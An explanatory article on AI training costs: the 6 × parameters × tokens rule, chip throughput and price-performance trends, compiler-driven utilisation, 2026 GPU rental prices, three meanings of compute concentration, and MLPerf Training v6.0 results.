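# How Hardware and Compiler Efficiency Affect AI Training Costs and the Concentration of Compute

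## How chips, software and prices set the cost of training a model

Training an AI model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input, until its outputs fit a very large set of examples. For a large language model, this takes so much arithmetic that developers run thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The cost depends on how much arithmetic the model needs, how fast the chips do it and the hourly price of each chip. Chip designers have raised the speed with each generation, and software engineers have also raised it, partly through better compilers, the programs that turn a model's description into instructions for a chip.

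Cheaper training matters for policy because it affects how many organisations can build a given model. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, argue that overseeing the largest developers can address the most severe risks, but perhaps only temporarily, because falling costs later let others reproduce what those developers built. It is easy to misjudge whether costs fall this way, and for whom, because "cost" and "concentration" each refer to several quantities that can move in opposite directions.

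### Counting the arithmetic

Engineers measure the size of a training run by the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it takes. They measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have fractional parts.

Nearly all the work in a language model is matrix multiplication, which makes the total easy to estimate. The derivation in How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, part of an online textbook by Google DeepMind researchers, starts from a single token, which is a word or a piece of one. When the model reads the token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so this forward pass costs 2 operations per parameter. Training then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change. That takes two more matrix multiplications of the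 same size, one to find the change itself and one to carry the error signal to the layer before, and so adds 4 operations. Hence

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 16.7 trillion tokens takes about 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models and chips, estimates that the original GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra each took more than that. xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, was the first model it estimated at over 10^26 FLOP.

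The rule is an approximation that leaves out the comparisons between tokens in a model's attention layers. These comparisons take more computation than the rest of the model only for very long texts, beyond about 64,000 tokens in a model whose layers are 8,000 numbers wide. For mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, only the parameters that a token passes through count.

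### What the chip contributes

Peak throughput is the most operations per second that a chip can do according to its specification. The figure always belongs to a number format, meaning the way the chip encodes each number in bits. FP32 uses 32 bits, FP16 and BF16 use 16, and FP8 uses 8. Formats with more bits are more precise but need more storage and more computing, as Epoch AI explains in its database of AI chips, and developers have moved to shorter formats as new chips came to support them. NVIDIA, the dominant seller of these chips, has also since 2017 built in tensor cores, circuits that multiply small matrices in one go. The first version multiplied two 4-by-4 matrices and added a third in a single clock cycle, according to Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*

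The table compares NVIDIA's H100, a common yardstick for AI compute, with the Rubin chip that NVIDIA sells now.

| Per chip | H100 | Rubin | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak, BF16 (trillion FLOP/s) | 989 | 4,000 | 4.0 |
| Peak, FP8 (trillion FLOP/s) | 1,979 | 17,500 | 8.8 |
| Peak, 4-bit, for training (trillion FLOP/s) | no hardware support | 35,000 | – |
| Memory size (GB) | 80 | 288 | 3.6 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 3.35 | 19.2 | 5.7 |
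| Link to other chips (TB/s) | 0.9 | 3 | 3.3 |

Rubin is four times as fast as the H100, or nearly nine times, depending on the format. NVIDIA's specification sheet for the H100 lists twice the throughput in the table because its figure is for sparse matrices, in which at least two of every four neighbouring values are zero. The table gives the peak for ordinary dense matrices. According to How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines*, H100s usually reach only 80–85% of this dense peak, while Google's chips, called TPUs, get closer to 95% of theirs.

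Arithmetic units also have to wait for data. An H100 can do close to 300 operations in the time it takes to load one byte from its memory, so any step that does fewer than 300 operations per byte leaves some of the chip idle. Multiplying two long lists of numbers pairwise and adding up the results takes half an operation per byte, which would hold an H100 below 0.2% of its peak. Multiplying two large matrices keeps the chip much busier because it uses each number it loads many times. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and arithmetic units, therefore matters almost as much as peak throughput, but Del Sozzo and colleagues found that it has grown much more slowly.

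Memory size sets a different limit. The example's 100 billion parameters take 200 GB at two bytes each, more than double an H100's memory, and training must also store intermediate results for the backward pass. How To Scale Your Model calculates that storing all of these results would take roughly 84 TB for a 64-layer model processing 4 million tokens at a time. Developers therefore split a model across many chips, which must then exchange partial results. In one example from How To Scale Your Model, two TPUs share a matrix multiplication, and the exchange takes longer than the arithmetic unless the split dimension exceeds about 8,755 entries. Faster links ease this constraint. In NVIDIA's GB200 rack, 72 chips exchange data at 1.8 TB/s each and can work like one very large chip.

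Developers also pay for electricity. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the organisation's methods, multiplies chip power by 1.82 to account for the rest of the server and by 1.08 for cooling and other losses in the building, which brings the total to about 1.4 kilowatts per chip. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs about 11 cents an hour. Electricity is therefore a small part of the bill, although a shortage of it can still prevent a developer from running its chips.

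### Kernels, compilers and utilisation

A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, or several joined operations, on the chip. In NVIDIA's programming system, it is a function that many threads execute in parallel. Training a model means launching a long series of kernels. Engineers write the most important ones by hand, and compilers produce many of the others. XLA, a widely used compiler, takes the model as a graph of operations, merges neighbouring operations to move less data to and from memory, plans memory use and emits machine instructions for the particular chip (OpenXLA, *XLA architecture*). These steps don't change the model, and the time they save varies widely. In *Deep Learning Compilers*, Wen, Wang and Jiao (2026) measured speedups of up to 8.21 times on computations that suit merging and little improvement on some others.

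Utilisation measures how well all of this works. It is the share of peak throughput that a run turns into useful model arithmetic, and specialists call it model FLOP utilisation, or MFU. For one training step, the guide *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026) gives it as

utilisation = (6 × parameters × tokens in the step) ÷ (number of chips × peak throughput × seconds per step)

Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) counts only the operations the model needs, while hardware FLOP utilisation also counts repeated work. Developers often repeat work to save memory, discarding intermediate results and computing them again during the backward pass. If a run repeats the whole forward pass, the chips do 8 operations per parameter per token instead of the 6 the model needs, so a hardware utilisation of 53% corresponds to an MFU of 40%. Epoch AI puts typical utilisation for large runs at 30–50%.

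Training can get cheaper even when utilisation falls, because utilisation is a percentage of the chip's peak speed, which depends on the number format. Suppose a developer runs H100s at 40% of their BF16 peak, which is 396 trillion useful operations per second. After switching to FP8, the developer reaches only 30% of peak, but the peak is twice as high, so each chip does 594 trillion useful operations per second and the run finishes in two thirds of the time.

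### The cost identity

The pieces now fit together. A chip delivers peak throughput × utilisation in useful operations each second. Dividing the operations that the model needs by that rate gives the chip time, and multiplying the chip time by its price gives the cost:

cost = operations ÷ (peak throughput × utilisation) × price per chip-hour

The cost of a training run is its total FLOP divided by the FLOP/s each chip achieves, divided by 3,600 to convert seconds to hours, and multiplied by the hourly price per chip. A run of 10^25 FLOP on chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, about that of an H100 in BF16, takes 6.94 million chip-hours at 40% utilisation, or 29 days on 10,000 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, it costs $13.9 million. At 50% utilisation, the same run takes 5.56 million chip-hours and costs $11.1 million. The chips work 25% faster but the cost falls by 20%, because cost is inversely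 proportional to utilisation.

Epoch AI uses the same relation in reverse to estimate the size of training runs when developers do not disclose it. OpenAI reported that its image model iGPT-L took about 2,500 days of chip time on NVIDIA's V100. With a peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 30%, that comes to 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Epoch AI prefers to count operations from the model's design when it can, because utilisation is often a guess.

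The price per chip-hour deserves as much attention as the engineering. For a developer that rents, it is a market price, and it moves with demand. One-year rental contracts for an H100 rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, from a research firm that follows the chip industry. The effect on the example run is large:

| Utilisation | Chip-hours | Cost at $1.70 | Cost at $2.00 | Cost at $2.35 |
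|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 6.94 million | $11.8 million | $13.9 million | $16.3 million |
| 50% | 5.56 million | $9.4 million | $11.1 million | $13.1 million |

A developer that raised utilisation from 40% to 50% over those five months would still have paid more to train on the same chips in March than in October.

A developer that owns its chips has to work out an hourly price for itself. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) calculate this price by writing the hardware off as newer chips make it obsolete. In their model, it loses about 28% of its value in the first year. For a chip that costs $30,000, the figure Epoch AI uses for an H100 in 2023, their formula gives about $1.10 an hour before servers, networking and electricity. Hardware progress therefore makes the next chip a better buy but raises the hourly charge on the chips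 a developer already has, because they lose value sooner.

Counting only the share of the hardware's value that a training run uses up gives a much lower cost than counting the full purchase price. Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4's final training run cost $40 million in hardware and energy, but that the chips and their supporting equipment cost $800 million to acquire. Somebody had to finance the larger amount before the run could start. The $40 million also leaves out salaries, experiments and failed attempts. Cottier and colleagues estimate that experiments and failed attempts bring the compute for developing a model to between 1.2 and 4 times that of the final run.

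### Three kinds of efficiency

Training gets cheaper through any term in the identity, and it helps to keep the terms apart.

The usual measure of hardware efficiency is price-performance, a chip's peak throughput per dollar of its price. Epoch AI finds that price-performance has grown about 49% a year since 2023 across the chips sold. It depends partly on the buyer, because Google and Amazon design chips for themselves and pay roughly what it costs to make them, while most other developers pay a price that includes the designer's profit.

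Software efficiency is the share of a chip's peak performance that a training run uses. Better kernels and compilers raise this utilisation, as do better ways to split a model across many chips.

Algorithmic efficiency is how few operations a model needs to reach a given level of performance, regardless of the chip. A better model design or better training data lowers the operations term without changing the others.

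Because the terms multiply, moderate gains in each can combine into a large saving. If a dollar buys 1.5 times the peak throughput, utilisation rises from 40% to 50% and a better algorithm halves the operations needed, the cost of the $13.9 million run falls by a factor of 3.75, to $3.7 million. Pilz and colleagues use a simpler two-step scheme, in which money buys operations and operations produce performance. That is enough for their purposes, but the scheme has no separate term for utilisation, so it can't be used to separate the effect of a better compiler from that of a cheaper chip.

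The three kinds of efficiency overlap. Training in 8-bit numbers needs a chip that supports the format, kernels that use it and a training method that works despite the lost precision, so the gain depends on all three. Improving one kind of efficiency can also make another worse. Mixture-of-experts models reduce the number of operations but make the chips exchange more data, because each token has to be sent to the chips that hold its sub-networks and back. If such a design halved the operations but utilisation fell from 40% to 30%, the cost would fall by a third rather than by half.

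### Fixed-capability cost and frontier cost

All of these gains lower the fixed-capability cost, which is the cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, according to figures that Pilz and colleagues cite.

Frontier cost is the cost of training the most compute-intensive models of each period. Cottier and colleagues define these as the models that ranked among the ten largest by training compute when they came out, and find that their cost has risen steeply since 2016. This is consistent with the ImageNet figures, because the number of operations in the largest runs doubled about every six months from 2010, much faster than the price of an operation fell. Frontier developers therefore paid more each year for larger runs.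 Claims that the cost of training AI has fallen sharply and that it has risen sharply can both be correct, depending on which cost is meant.

### Three meanings of compute concentration

"Concentration" is also ambiguous, since it can refer to who owns the chips, who uses them, or who can afford to train a model of a given performance.

The companies that own AI chips are often not the ones that use them. OpenAI, for example, has trained models on Microsoft's cloud, so a count of chips by owner attributes some of the chips used for OpenAI's models to Microsoft. Renting also changes who can afford a training run, since a developer pays for chip-hours instead of buying the chips. But this only helps if there are chips to rent, and SemiAnalysis reported that in early 2026 on-demand capacity had sold out for every type of GPU.

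An invented example with a large developer, A, and a small one, B, shows how much the three meanings can differ. Capacity is given in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same computing capacity. At the start, each developer uses only its own chips. Some years later, A has bought many more, while B has bought none but rents 1,000 from A, the most its budget allows. Over the same years, better software and algorithms have cut the capacity needed to train model X to a quarter of what it was.

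| | At the start | Later |
|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents that A owns | 10,000 | 80,000 |
| H100-equivalents that B owns | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| A's share of ownership | 91% | 99% |
| H100-equivalents that A uses | 10,000 | 79,000 |
| H100-equivalents that B uses | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| A's share of use | 91% | 98% |
| H100-equivalents needed to train X in 100 days | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Who can afford to train X in 100 days | A | A and B |

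Ownership and use of compute have both become more concentrated, but B can now train X, which only A could do before. The largest run A can attempt was 10 times the size of B's at the start and is now about 40 times the size.

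## What chip specifications and prices show

After adjusting for inflation, a dollar spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought about two and a half times as much peak computing capacity as a dollar spent at the start of 2023. Epoch AI calculated this from estimates of how many chips each designer sold and what buyers paid. Across the 24 chips in its analysis, price-performance grew by an average of 49% a year (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown much faster, rising fivefold a year since 2020, and training costs are climbing 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a set of charts updated in November 2026.

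### How the average is formed

For each quarter, Epoch AI divides the combined performance of all the chips sold by the total amount that buyers spent on them:

performance per dollar = sum of (performance × units sold) ÷ sum of (price × units sold)

Performance in this formula is a chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the number format. An H100 can do 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers or 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers, and the product is about 15,800 trillion either way. Multiplying by the number of bits keeps a chip's performance from doubling just because its designer quotes a speed for a format half as long. The price covers the chip or the module that carries it, but not the rest of the server.

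A chip's price times its units sold is what buyers spent on it, so the formula averages performance per dollar across chips, giving more weight to those on which buyers spent more. The table applies the formula to the last quarter of 2025, using Epoch AI's figures. Performance per dollar is relative to an H100 at its 2025 price of $26,000.

| Chip | Performance per dollar | Spending ($ billion) | Product |
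|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 and H200 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.6 |
| NVIDIA GB200 | 1.76 | 15.51 | 27.3 |
| NVIDIA GB300 | 2.33 | 32.03 | 74.6 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 4.38 | 1.34 | 5.9 |
| Google TPU v6e | 5.88 | 1.63 | 9.6 |
| All others | 2.42 | 9.00 | 21.8 |
| Total | | 60.12 | 139.8 |

Dividing 139.8 by 60.12 gives an average of 2.33, compared with 0.92 in the first quarter of 2023. NVIDIA's Blackwell-generation GB200 and GB300 accounted for 79% of the spending at the end of 2025, so the 2.33 average mostly reflects those two chips.

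Price-performance grew very unevenly between the two dates. It rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers ordered Blackwell chips instead of the H100. Epoch AI assigns every chip except the H100 and H200 a single price for the whole period, so the figures for individual chips hardly change, and the average rises mainly when buyers move to better chips. Most buyers had moved by the third quarter of 2025, when the average was already 2.27, so it grew very little in the final quarter.

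The growth rate therefore depends on how it is measured. From the first quarter to the last, price-performance grew by 40% a year. Epoch AI's 49% is the slope of a trend line through all twelve quarters, which is steeper because the big increase came between two flat stretches. A longer comparison supports the higher figure. In constant dollars, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times what NVIDIA charged for its P100 in 2016 and delivers roughly 200 times the performance. Its price-performance is thus 37 times as high, which is also growth of about 49% a year over nine years.

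The average can also rise for reasons unrelated to chip design. In the first quarter of 2025, buyers spent $4.4 billion on the H20, a slower chip that NVIDIA made for China to comply with US export rules. The H20 offers little performance for its price, and leaving it out would raise that quarter's average from 1.60 to 1.75. Buyers had stopped buying it by the last quarter, which accounts for some of the average's growth during 2025.

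### Why earlier estimates were lower

Older studies found slower progress. An earlier Epoch AI study of 470 graphics processing units (GPUs) released between 2006 and 2021 found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years (about 33% a year). For the 26 that researchers commonly used in machine learning, it doubled every 2.07 years (40% a year). *Trends in machine learning hardware* (Epoch AI, 2023), which covered 47 AI chips, found a doubling time of 2.1 years. *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) reported a slower rate than either study.

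Some of the disagreement may be noise, since the 95% confidence interval for the 26 machine-learning GPUs runs from 25% to 57% a year and includes the new estimate. But the studies also measured different things.

Older estimates counted each chip model once, however many units its designer sold. An average weighted by sales reflects what people bought, so it captures both better chips and better choices by buyers. Epoch AI had noticed this problem in its study of 470 GPUs. It suspected that the faster trend for machine-learning GPUs partly reflected laboratories spending more on top models. It considered a doubling time of about 2.5 years the more reliable guide to technological progress.

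The period each analysis covers matters at least as much. Rahman published in October 2024, when Blackwell chips were only beginning to sell, and a sales-weighted series ending that summer would have shown almost no progress. The 2026 analysis includes the whole jump that came with Blackwell.

The two older Epoch AI studies mainly compared speeds on 32-bit numbers, which modern training mostly avoids, so they missed much of the benefit of tensor cores. It is less clear how much this changes the trend. A 2019 study by Bergal found doubling times of 4.4 years for 32-bit arithmetic, 3.0 years for 16-bit, and 1.8 years for a combined 16-bit multiply-and-add. Epoch AI found almost no difference between the 16-bit and 32-bit trends in its own data, and suspected that Bergal's 1.8-year figure came from having only nine data points.

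The studies also treated prices differently. For a comparison of leading chips, Epoch AI divided the price of an eight-GPU NVIDIA server by eight, so each chip's price includes a share of the cost of the server and its internal network. It adjusted for inflation with a producer price index for the data industry. The 2026 analysis uses the price of the chip alone and the consumer price index. Adjusting for inflation raises growth in the 2026 analysis from 45% to 49% a year, because a chip whose price stays the same gets cheaper relative to everything else. No index tracks the prices of AI goods specifically. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* also uses consumer prices, because they show what else the money could have bought.

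All of these estimates are far below "Huang's law", named after Jensen Huang, then NVIDIA's chief executive, who spoke of a 25-fold improvement every five years, or 90% a year. But Huang was describing performance, and a faster chip can also cost more.

### Where the gains come from

A new chip can be faster because it does more arithmetic with the same resources or because it uses more resources, but only the first reliably lowers the cost of each operation.

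Much of the improvement comes from transistors, the switches in a chip's circuits. *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that the number of transistors per chip doubled every 2.9 years, while peak 32-bit performance doubled every 2.3 years. Clock speed, the number of cycles a chip's circuits run per second, did not change significantly. Chips therefore became faster mainly by doing more operations at once, and their performance grew somewhat more than the added transistors alone would explain. Extra transistors lower the cost of an operation when manufacturers can add them without raising the chip's price in proportion.

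Specialised design accounts for much of the rest. A chip with tensor cores uses less of its area and time to fetch instructions and hold intermediate values. Shorter number formats help because their circuits take up less space and each number takes less time to move. Epoch AI found that chips were on average about 8 times as fast at 16-bit arithmetic on tensor cores as at ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and about 13 times as fast with 8-bit integers. For the H100, the ratios were about 15 and 30. Epoch AI estimates that the average gains from shorter formats equal 3 to 9 years of ordinary progress.

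These gains directly lower the cost of training because the same silicon does more useful work. They are also harder to repeat, since a designer can halve the length of the numbers only a few times, and each step helps only if developers can still train good models at the lower precision. Epoch AI's 2026 measure leaves out these savings because it multiplies speed by the number of bits. A chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long gets the same score, although a developer who can train in the shorter format pays half as much per operation.

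Estimates of the underlying growth in speed vary. When Epoch AI introduced its hardware database, it estimated that raw operations per second grew around 20% a year, with further gains from tensor cores and shorter number formats. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, found growth of 36% a year for 16-bit arithmetic and a similar trend for 32-bit.

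Training depends on memory capacity and bandwidth, but neither adds to a chip's peak throughput. In the 2023 study, both doubled only about every four years. Adding memory raises a chip's price and so worsens its price-performance as measured by peak throughput, even though it may lower the cost of training.

Making a chip larger is the clearest case of using more resources. If a designer doubles the silicon and both the speed and the price double, the buyer pays the same for each operation. The price per operation can even rise, because a larger piece of silicon is more likely to contain a defect. The machines that print the most advanced circuits can cover at most 858 square millimetres at a time, so designers who want a bigger chip join several pieces of silicon in one package. Larger chips still have an advantage for training, since fewer of them have to exchange data. The GB300 is 200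 times as fast as the P100 and costs 5.5 times as much, so buyers get about 37 times as much computing for the same money.

In the 2023 study, 32-bit performance also grew faster than performance per watt, by about 35% a year compared with 26%, which implies that chips drew more electricity. Rahman, in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, found that energy efficiency improved faster for 16-bit arithmetic on tensor cores. Electricity is a small part of the cost of a training run, so better energy efficiency saves little money directly. It matters more to a developer whose data centre can't get any more power, because efficiency then determines how many operations the whole site can do.

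### Different buyers pay different prices

No buyer could choose freely among all the chips in the table for the end of 2025. Google's TPU v6e delivers 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as an H100, and NVIDIA's GB300 delivers 2.3 times as much. The H20 delivered 0.32 times as much as the H100 in the last quarter in which anyone bought it. A Chinese company that bought H20s therefore paid about seven times as much for the same peak performance as an American company that bought GB300s.

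The TPU's lead is partly due to how its price was estimated. Google didn't sell its chips during this period, so Epoch AI had no market price to use and instead estimated what Google paid by adding production costs to the profit of Broadcom, which supplies the chips. NVIDIA's customers also pay NVIDIA's profit. Ford and King (2026), in *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%*, give the company's gross margin as 75%, so production costs are only a quarter of its sales revenue. If that margin applied to the GB300 and a buyer could get one at production cost, its performance per dollar would be about 9.3 times that of an H100 at its market price, compared with 5.9 times for the TPU. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of which company designs the better chip, but it shows how much cheaper computing can be for a company that doesn't pay another designer's margin.

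This hardly affects the overall average, because buyers spent much more on NVIDIA's chips. The table's three NVIDIA entries average 2.13, compared with 2.33 overall. TPUs may have more weight in later data. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the previous quarter. Google and Broadcom have also begun selling TPUs to outside customers, including Anthropic, and those customers will pay more than Google does.

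Large customers can also negotiate lower prices. Wallstreetcn's *SemiAnalysis in-depth interpretation of TPU* (2025), which covers estimates by SemiAnalysis, reports that OpenAI obtained a discount of about 30% on NVIDIA systems by threatening to buy TPUs. That discount gives about 43% more computing per dollar. A buyer without that leverage would wait nearly eleven months for the same improvement if chips kept improving at the average rate.

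At the other extreme, export controls cut some buyers off from the ordinary market. The prices of restricted NVIDIA chips on China's black market more than doubled in the first half of 2026, according to a Financial Times report cited in IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026). Performance per dollar for those buyers therefore fell by more than half, even though the chips hadn't changed. Epoch AI's series can't show any of these differences because it uses one representative price per chip.

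### Memory shortages and rental prices in 2026

The series ends in December 2025, and prices have since risen because of a memory shortage. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis expected contract prices for two common types of memory chip to reach four to five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised prices by more than the increase in their memory costs, and some data centre operators delayed or abandoned projects as a result. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Eyes More Than 15% Price Hikes for Vera Rubin* (2026) forecast that contract prices for server memory would rise another 13–18% in the third quarter of 2026 and keep rising each quarter through the second half of 2027.

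NVIDIA has been passing these costs on. Ford and King reported in August that servers with its chips would cost over 15% more in many cases from early 2027. In November, Shilov (2026) reported in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that rising costs had led the company to revise its pricing for the 2028 financial year. Buyers are ordering anyway, and the Vera Rubin systems brought in $20 billion in their first quarter on sale. A 15% increase is fairly small, because better chips make up for it in about four months if price-performance improves by 49% a year.

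A bigger problem with relying on chip prices is that chips make up a shrinking share of a server's cost. According to a Morgan Stanley analysis cited by TrendForce, GPUs once made up more than 80% of the cost of an AI server, but they make up roughly half that share in the next generation of systems. Suppose GPUs account for 80% of the cost of an old server and 40% of the cost of a new one, and the new GPUs cost half as much per operation. An old server with $1.00 worth of GPUs costs $1.25 in total. A new server with the same peak throughput needs only $0.50 worth of GPUs but also costs $1.25, so the buyer's cost per operation is unchanged even though the chip's price-performance has doubled.

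Developers who rent chips have seen prices rise too. H100 rents rose sharply over the winter of 2025–26, although until late 2025 most people in the industry had expected them to fall steeply once Blackwell chips became available. Rents for newer chips then rose as well. According to figures from the data company Silicon Data, reported in TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*, the spot rent of a Blackwell B200 rose by 28% from May to November 2026. Rents rose by 22% on twelve-month contracts and by 14% on 24-month contracts. A developer who signed a twelve-month contract in November therefore got 18% less computing per dollar than one who signed in May for the same chip.

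Old chips have kept their value surprisingly well. Eastmoney's *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (2026) reported that on NVIDIA's earnings call in November 2026, its interim chief executive Colette Kress said customers were renewing long-term rentals of Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, at up to twice the original price. Companies that own these chips benefit because the chips lose value more slowly than a standard depreciation schedule assumes, while companies whose contracts are running out face the higher price. Rental terms also favour large developers that plan ahead. SemiAnalysis found that AI laboratories dominate contracts of four to five years, which often cover tens of thousands of chips, while smaller developers mostly rent for one to three years.

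H100 rental prices vary even at the same point in time. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared an index of transactions at neoclouds, companies that specialise in renting out GPUs, with the rates 34 providers advertised. IntuitionLabs checked individual providers' price lists in the same month. The last column of the table applies each price to the earlier example, a run of 10^25 operations that takes 6.94 million chip-hours at 40% utilisation.

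| H100 price, October 2026 | Per chip-hour | Cost of the example run |
|---|---|---|
| Neocloud transactions | $2.74 | $19 million |
| Median advertised rate | $3.53 | $25 million |
| Runpod and Lambda, list price | $3.99 | $28 million |
| Amazon, prepaid blocks | $5.97 | $41 million |
| Amazon, on demand | $6.88 | $48 million |

Nobody would run such a large job at Amazon's on-demand rate, and the services differ in flexibility and support. Still, the highest price for the same chip is 2.5 times the lowest, a gap about as large as the improvement in average price-performance between 2023 and 2025.

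### Peak speed and real work

All of these figures describe what a chip could do under ideal conditions. The 2023 study cites earlier work that put utilisation in machine-learning training between 20% and 70% of peak performance, depending on the size of the model and how developers split it across chips. If a developer gets 40% of the peak from H100s but only 30% from GB300s, for example, the newer chip's advantage per dollar shrinks from a factor of 2.3 to about 1.7.

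A ranking by price-performance can also favour chips that are no use for large training runs. Among the chips in the 2023 study, AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX was the best value for 32-bit arithmetic. With 4-bit integers, NVIDIA's RTX 4090 offered about ten times as many operations per dollar as the Radeon. Both are consumer graphics cards, which lack the fast links between chips that a large run needs. The H100's dedicated links are seven times as fast as the standard connection. Price-performance also leaves out reliability, which matters when thousands of chips have to work together for weeks.

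SemiAnalysis reported in 2026 that some training jobs still had their best price-performance on H100s, although Blackwell chips offer about twice as much peak performance per dollar of purchase price. The H100's lower rental price may be part of the reason. Engineers can't tell from specifications how much of the difference comes from the speed developers get in practice, so they have to time the same training job on both chips.

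## What the MLPerf training benchmark shows

MLPerf Training is the AI industry's standard test of training speed. Chip designers, server makers and cloud companies train the same models on their own systems and report how long each one takes. MLCommons, the consortium that runs the benchmark, publishes new results about every six months. In the June 2026 round, the fastest entry finished the largest test, DeepSeek-V3, in 2.02 minutes. It used 8,192 chips and nearly twice as much total chip time as an entry with 256 chips of the same type.

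### How the test works

Every test has a dataset, a reference model and a quality target. One test uses Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from Meta with 405 billion parameters. The dataset is C4, a collection of web text, and the target is a log perplexity of 5.6. Log perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about the next token, and 5.6 is equivalent to choosing among about 270 equally likely tokens. An entrant trains the model and checks it at intervals on text held back from training. Timing stops when the model reaches the target.

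Chance affects how quickly a model learns, so a single timing isn't reliable. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*, entrants therefore run each test a set number of times, drop the fastest and slowest results and average the rest. If five runs took 10.1, 10.2, 10.4, 10.6 and 11.9 minutes, the result would be 10.4 minutes. The remaining noise is very roughly ±2.5% for image tests and ±5% for the others. To stop entrants gaining from a lucky run, MLCommons adjusts the time upwards if a run reaches the target with less training than the reference model needs at the same settings.

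Most entries are in the closed division, where entrants must train the reference model. An earlier version of the rules, in MLCommons' *MLPerf Training Benchmark Suite Results*, also requires the same optimiser, the procedure for changing the parameters after each step. Entrants can rewrite the code and choose how to divide the work among their chips. In the open division, they can also change the model or the training method, so those results are less useful for comparing chips.

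### Why the clock stops at a quality target

Many older benchmarks measured throughput, such as the number of images a system processed per second, but engineers can raise throughput without finishing training any sooner. A model trains on one batch of examples at a time and updates its parameters after each batch. Larger batches keep more chips busy, but the model usually needs more examples in total. If a larger batch raises throughput by 50% and the model needs 60% more examples, training takes about 7% longer. Shorter number formats can also raise throughput, but the lost precision can slow learning.

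Researchers at Stanford University launched DAWNBench in 2017 to measure the time and cost of training a model to a fixed accuracy. Its target for image classification was 93% on ImageNet, and Pilz and colleagues cite falling costs for reaching that same accuracy. MLPerf followed in 2018 and kept the time measure but dropped the cost measure.

In 2026, the server maker HPE showed how much the training settings matter. According to its statement in MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0*, HPE first trained Llama 3.1 405B to the target in 475 minutes on a single rack of NVIDIA's GB300 chips. Shortening the warm-up, an opening phase in which the updates gradually get larger, cut the time to 158 minutes, and also using a smaller batch cut it to 50. These were open-division entries on unchanged hardware, so a throughput benchmark would have missed nearly all of the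 improvement. Much of it also wouldn't carry over to a full training run, because warm-up is only a small part of one.

### The June 2026 round

For version 6.0 of the benchmark, 24 organisations submitted entries covering 95 systems, according to MLCommons (2026). This version added two tests with mixture-of-experts models, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. GPT-OSS 20B has 21 billion and uses 3.6 billion, so it can run on a single server with eight chips. MLCommons included it for organisations without the resources to train the largest models.

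The table gives the fastest time on each test, from NVIDIA. The last column shows chip-hours, which are the number of chips multiplied by the minutes and divided by 60. For DeepSeek-V3, 8,192 chips × 2.02 minutes ÷ 60 comes to 276 chip-hours.

| Test | Chips | Minutes | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 671B | 8,192 GB300 | 2.02 | 276 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 512 GB300 | 7.43 | 63 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 8,192 GB200 | 7.07 | 965 |
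| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 GB200 | 4.46 | 76 |
| Llama 2 70B, fine-tuning | 512 GB300 | 0.40 | 3.4 |
| FLUX.1, image generation | 512 GB300 | 17.1 | 146 |
| DLRM-dcnv2, recommendations | 64 GB300 | 0.67 | 0.7 |

NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* makes it easy to confuse two separate DeepSeek-V3 runs. It describes a run on 8,192 GB200 chips, then lists the record time of 2.02 minutes without naming a chip. In statements that MLCommons published, NVIDIA reports the GB200 run as its own, while the cloud company CoreWeave reports 2.02 minutes on 8,192 GB300s. NVIDIA's run took 3.34 minutes, according to the results in Wccftech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Sweeps Every MLPerf 6.0 Benchmark With No Competition In Sight* (2026).

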